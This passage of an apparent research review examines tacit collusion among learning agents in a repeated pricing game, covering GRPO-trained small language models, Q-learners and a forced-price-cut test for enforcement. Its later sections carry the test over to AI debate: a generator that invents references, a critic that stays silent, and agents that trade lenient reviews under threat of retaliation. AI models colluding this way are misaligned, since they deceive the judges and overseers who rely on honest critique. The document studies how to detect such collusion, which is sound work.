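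Most of these experiments use the pricing game from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sells

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2 - p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2 - p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2 - p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

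and earns $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. At a price of 1.473, neither firm can raise its current profit by changing its own price alone. This is the competitive or Nash price. The firms' joint profit is highest at 1.925, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
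|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

When both firms charge the monopoly price, either can raise its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 by cutting to 1.66. High prices therefore need something that makes cutting unattractive. Suppose the rival responds by charging the Nash price for ever. The cheater gains 0.07 once and then loses about 0.11 in every later period. If it values each period's profit at $\delta$ times that of the period before, the threat deters it when

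$$\delta > \frac{0.41 - 0.34}{0.41 - 0.22} \approx 0.4$$

Economists call this enforcement. It distinguishes collusion from high prices that have other causes, such as two firms overcharging because neither understands its market.

### The forced price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for enforcement directly. They copy a running market, including both agents, their histories and all future random draws, then force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. The original and the copy both continue, so any difference in the other agent's behaviour comes from the cut, apart from a little noise in how the models run. For example, if both agents were charging 1.81, the forced cut lowers one agent's price to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still 1.81 in the original, which is a response of 1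 per unit of the cut.

Even without collusion, a firm that maximises only its current profit lowers its price when its rival does, in this game by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it exceeds this baseline and the rival gains nothing from its cut. They don't consider what rule produced the response, so an agent that blindly copies its rival's last price can still count as enforcing a high price.

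The baseline makes a large difference. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar test on other agents in the same game. Where the rival could see the cut, ordinary profit-seeking explained between a third and a half of what had looked like punishment, and in one condition all of it.

### What small language models learned

Tran and Yu used GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The prompt showed it the last eight periods, and it replied with a price. Each episode lasted 16 periods. Training credited each price with the profit from its own period and with later profits, discounted by 10% per period. Without credit for later profits, a model could not learn to punish a rival, because punishment costs money now and pays off only if the rival behaves better afterwards.

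The untrained model charged a median price of 8.60 and ignored its rival. Training took three forms, which differed only in the opponent. Afterwards, the researchers paired each trained policy with a copy of itself and ran the forced-cut test. The last column adds up the cheater's gain over nine periods, in units of one period's Nash profit:

| Opponent in training | Usual price | Profit relative to Nash | Response per unit of the cut | Cheater's gain |
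|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies its last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats (first of nine runs) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to set its price 0.50 above its cost, whatever the other copy did. This is a fixed habit, because when the researchers multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the Nash markup was now 4.73. The forced price cut loses money here only because the price is already close to the Nash price, so a cut that loses money is not enough to show enforcement.

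Undercutting a rival that copies prices wins customers for one period, and then the rival matches the lower price. The model learned to keep its price high in all three runs. It never learned to retaliate against price cuts, because this rival never cuts first. When two models trained this way compete, each behaves as if the other would retaliate. Neither would, so the first to cut its price would profit.

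The cheating rival charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cuts it by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. A price war stops the cheating for ten periods. To start one, the model must respond to a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's price, which costs it 27% of a period's Nash profit. The model didn't learn to do this in any of the nine runs. It learned instead to match the cheater's last price, which doesn't stop this cheater but can punish a copy of the model that cuts its price.

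Four of the nine runs produced pairs that enforced a high price, two of them narrowly. In three others, the copies kept prices high and matched the forced cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the remaining two, prices fell to cost or below. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share of runs that produce enforcing pairs is 14% to 79%. Other small models trained against the same cheater enforced a high price in three of nine runs.

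Whether matching makes a cut unprofitable can depend on how long the test lasts. From a shared price of 2.00, a 10% cut gains the cheater 0.395 of a period's Nash profit. In the next period the cheater is back at 2.00 while its rival charges the lower price, which costs the cheater 0.434. If the two keep swapping prices in this way, and each period counts 95% as much as the one before, the cheater's total gain over an unlimited future is

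$$\frac{0.395 - 0.95 \times 0.434}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx -0.18$$

Over the test's nine periods, however, the total is +0.20, because the ninth is one of the cheater's good periods. A longer test might therefore have classified some of the runs differently.

Even in the runs where the firms enforced a high price, a small price cut usually raised the profit of the firm that made it. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so when the rival matches a cut of a few per cent, both firms move towards a more profitable price. In the first run, cuts of up to 5% raised the firm's profit and cuts of 20% reduced it.

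Models trained against the price-copier and models trained against the cheater charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, but only those trained against the cheater would respond to a price cut. Profits therefore can't show which models would respond. Past prices don't help either. They hardly ever vary, so a statistical analysis can't detect how one firm follows the other.

Tran and Yu also took a policy that enforced its price and trained it for another 50 iterations in self-play. All the attempts in each group now earned the same, so the rewards gave no learning signal. Neither copy ever tested the other's threat to match a price cut, and self-play did nothing to maintain that threat. After this training, the copies still matched a cut at first, but the effect faded sooner, and a 10% cut became slightly profitable.

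### Why no model learned the price war

Over an episode, charging the monopoly price and answering every cheat with a price war earns 5% more than the best alternative. Answering one early cheat with a price war instead of matching it adds about one period's Nash profit to the discounted total. GRPO would have given such a response a large advantage, but in each of the nine runs, the policies responded this way only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat.

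Matching is much easier to find than a price war because the prompt shows the rival's last price and the model only has to repeat it, whereas the price needed for a war appears nowhere. Lyu and colleagues found a similar obstacle for exploits that a policy rarely writes. Making the war more valuable didn't help. When the extra payoff from a war was about two and four times as large, the policies stopped charging high prices and settled at the Nash price.

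To check that rarity was the cause, Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars, and did so in 30% to 58% of its own responses. When they forced the wars but left them out of the update, the model didn't learn to start them.

Most of what the agent learned was specific to the circumstances of training. In three of the four runs, the copies retaliated only when a price cut was from the monopoly price or came early in a session. At 2.00, where they normally settled, they simply matched a 10% cut for one period, and the cut was profitable. A test that starts from one situation can therefore miss retaliation that would occur in another.

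Larger models don't necessarily start price wars more often. Four untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters started only two in 31,543 responses. But some models respond to price cuts before any training in the game. A December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, prompted to maximise long-run profit, matched forced cuts in full, although it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. A model that already punishes cuts doesn't have to discover punishment by chance during training. The results for small models may therefore be a poor guide to what stronger ones would learn.

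### Learners that try every price

The agents in the 2020 experiments by Calvano and colleagues were not language models. Each was a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation. With 15 possible prices and a memory of both firms' last prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. An entry $Q(s, a)$ estimates the long-run profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. After each period, the agent updates one entry:

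$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,Q(s, a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. This method is called Q-learning. The agent often picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less over a very long run.

Calvano and colleagues found that learning agents consistently come to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one agent cuts its price, a limited period of punishment follows, and prices then gradually return to their former level. In Tran and Yu's version, the rival lowered its price by 1.3 times the cheater's cut, and the cheater lost money by cutting. Against the same cheating rival, 49 of 50 Q-learners regularly used the price war that the language models missed, after about 30 times as much experience as the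 language models had. With a similar amount of experience, only one in 50 did.

Researchers now dispute whether the tabular agents deter each other from cutting prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same game and confirmed that a one-period price cut loses money in 92% of the pairs. Then they froze each agent in turn and calculated the most profitable way to play against it. The best plan, which may deviate for many periods, earned 17.5% more on average than carrying on as before. The agents kept prices high because they had stopped experimenting before they found such a plan.

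Forcing one agent to raise its price caused the same drop and recovery in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. An agent that responds to a price rise as it does to a price cut doesn't seem to be enforcing an agreement. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the Nash and monopoly levels. They conclude that each pair settles into its own routine and returns to it after almost any disturbance.

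This is partly a disagreement about definitions. A pair can pass a test with one forced cut and still fail a test that allows every possible deviation. The forced cut is still useful for ruling out collusion, because a rival that never responds can't be enforcing anything. A response is weaker evidence that the pair is colluding, and researchers should at least check that a harmless change doesn't provoke the same response.

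Results from other simulated markets are mixed. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, a 2026 study of bidding agents, when one agent was forced to deviate, the others punished and then forgave it in some scenarios, but in another it kept its gain. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) reports that agents using deep reinforcement learning in a trading game learned a response that hurts a deviating opponent and costs the punisher nothing on average. Agents that can punish this way may not face the difficulty of learning a costly price war.

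### The same market with a different learning rule

Arslan and colleagues first tried a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained by policy gradient (the family of methods that includes GRPO), and turned to Q-learning after that failed. In the controlled run, none of 48 probes showed a collusive outcome. A pair of firms counted as colluding only if a forced price cut led to apparent punishment and recovery from at least half of the starting positions, profits were more than 60% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, and the two firms' profits were similar.

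A follow-up experiment replaced the language model with a simple table, trained by policy gradient and given the relevant past prices directly. There was again no collusive outcome in 265 probes across 18 conditions and five random seeds. Q-learning on the same table did reach collusive outcomes, so the market allowed collusion. The failure to collude therefore didn't depend on having a language model. It depended on the learning rule, at least with this amount of training.

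Policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of the prices that a policy currently samples. Q-learning keeps an estimate for every price, and it can learn from randomly trying a price it would not otherwise choose. Each estimate includes the best profit that could follow. The experiment doesn't separate these features, but the forced price wars suggest that trying unusual prices accounts for much of the difference.

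A policy that already colludes may keep colluding even if the same training would never have taught it to start. When Arslan and colleagues started a policy-gradient learner from a collusive arrangement, it kept the arrangement in all 80 probes if it nearly always chose its preferred price, but lost it in all five seeds if it sampled prices more widely. The language model on its own lost the arrangement within 250 rounds.

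The main experiment used a hybrid agent in which a Q-learning table set the price. Some agents kept one partner throughout, and others switched at random among three. Keeping one partner raised average profits by 27% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profits, with an interval of 20% to 35%. The evidence on whether it also led to more punishment was inconclusive.

In half of the runs, agents couldn't see their rival's prices, so they couldn't detect or punish a price cut. Profits in these runs still averaged 53% of the way to the monopoly level when agents kept the same partner, compared with 23% when they switched partners, although the team had not planned this comparison. One possible explanation is that the partners' estimates rise together. When one agent tries a high price, the other earns more and raises its estimate of whatever price it was charging at the time. About half of the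 predictions the team derived from this explanation were correct. Whatever the cause, agents that learn together can reach high joint profits without any threat.

### Carrying the test over to a judge

The same test could, by inference, apply to agents that train against a judge. Suppose a generator supports its answers with invented references, the critic never objects, and the two meet over many rounds that both can remember. A researcher could proceed as follows:

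1. Freeze both agents and save the debate just before the critic's turn, including the memory of earlier rounds.
2. Copy it with the same random draws. In the copy, replace the critic's text with one that points out an invented reference.
3. Let both versions continue for several rounds, and compare the generator's behaviour and both agents' rewards.

If the generator behaves the same in both versions, its trick is a habit that doesn't depend on the critic. If its behaviour changes, it may just be defending its answer, as any generator would after an objection. The researcher therefore needs a baseline, such as a generator trained only to win the current verdict. A harsher response than the baseline's would be evidence of collusion if it made the critic lose more than it had gained by being honest. For example, if honesty gains the critic an extra 0.3 in one round and retaliation then takes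 away 0.1 in each of the next five, the critic loses 0.2 overall. If the retaliation stops after two rounds, the critic still gains 0.1.

Two controls from the market experiments seem worth copying. The first replaces the critic's text with a paraphrase, since any new wording may change what a language model writes next. The second repeats the test from several points in the debate, because a threat may exist at only some of them. The researcher could also reverse the roles by making the generator drop its invented references and watching how the critic responds.

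Collusion is harder to test for in text than in pricing. A price cut has a measurable size, and a formula gives the response of a firm that only wants current profit. Critiques have no similar measure or formula, so a researcher would have to train an agent to serve as the baseline, and the result would depend on how well that training worked.

### Why ordinary debates leave little room for collusion

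In debate training like Kenton and colleagues', a debate ends with its verdict, so neither player can punish the other afterwards. The same two policies are paired again on the next question, but they retain no memory of the last one, and training credits each turn only with the reward from its own debate. In the most similar market experiments, Tran and Yu credited each price only with that period's profit, and the Qwen3-0.6B policies settled close to the Nash price against all three kinds of opponent.

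A debate with several rounds doesn't solve this by itself. The players could react to each other before the verdict, but they would still have only one reward to divide.

The constant-sum reward is a more basic obstacle to collusion. Two firms can each earn 0.34 instead of 0.22 because their customers pay the difference. Two debaters can't both gain in this way because their combined reward is fixed, even if they meet repeatedly and remember earlier debates.

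This changes if the reward rule lets both players gain, as with the draw worth 0.6 to each side. Suppose a player who attacks while the other lets the draw stand earns 0.9 once, and that both then fight for an average of 0.5 in every later round. The condition from the pricing game becomes

$$\delta > \frac{0.9 - 0.6}{0.9 - 0.5} = 0.75$$

A player does better by not attacking if $\delta$, the value it places on each round relative to the one before, is more than 75%. In a single debate $\delta$ is effectively zero, so attacking is the better choice even when the payoff for a draw is this generous. Teammates who share one score would not need the threat of retaliation to stop them attacking each other.

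Debaters instructed to collude in experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues agreed less on the targeted questions, not more.

Tacit collusion seems more plausible among agents that work together for a long time, remember past interactions and receive separate rewards. Suppose two agents regularly review each other's reports, and a judge reads each report with its review before scoring the author. Both agents earn more if both reviews are lenient, and either can retaliate for a harsh review by writing one. Copying the system and making one agent write an honest review would show whether the leniency depends on retaliation.
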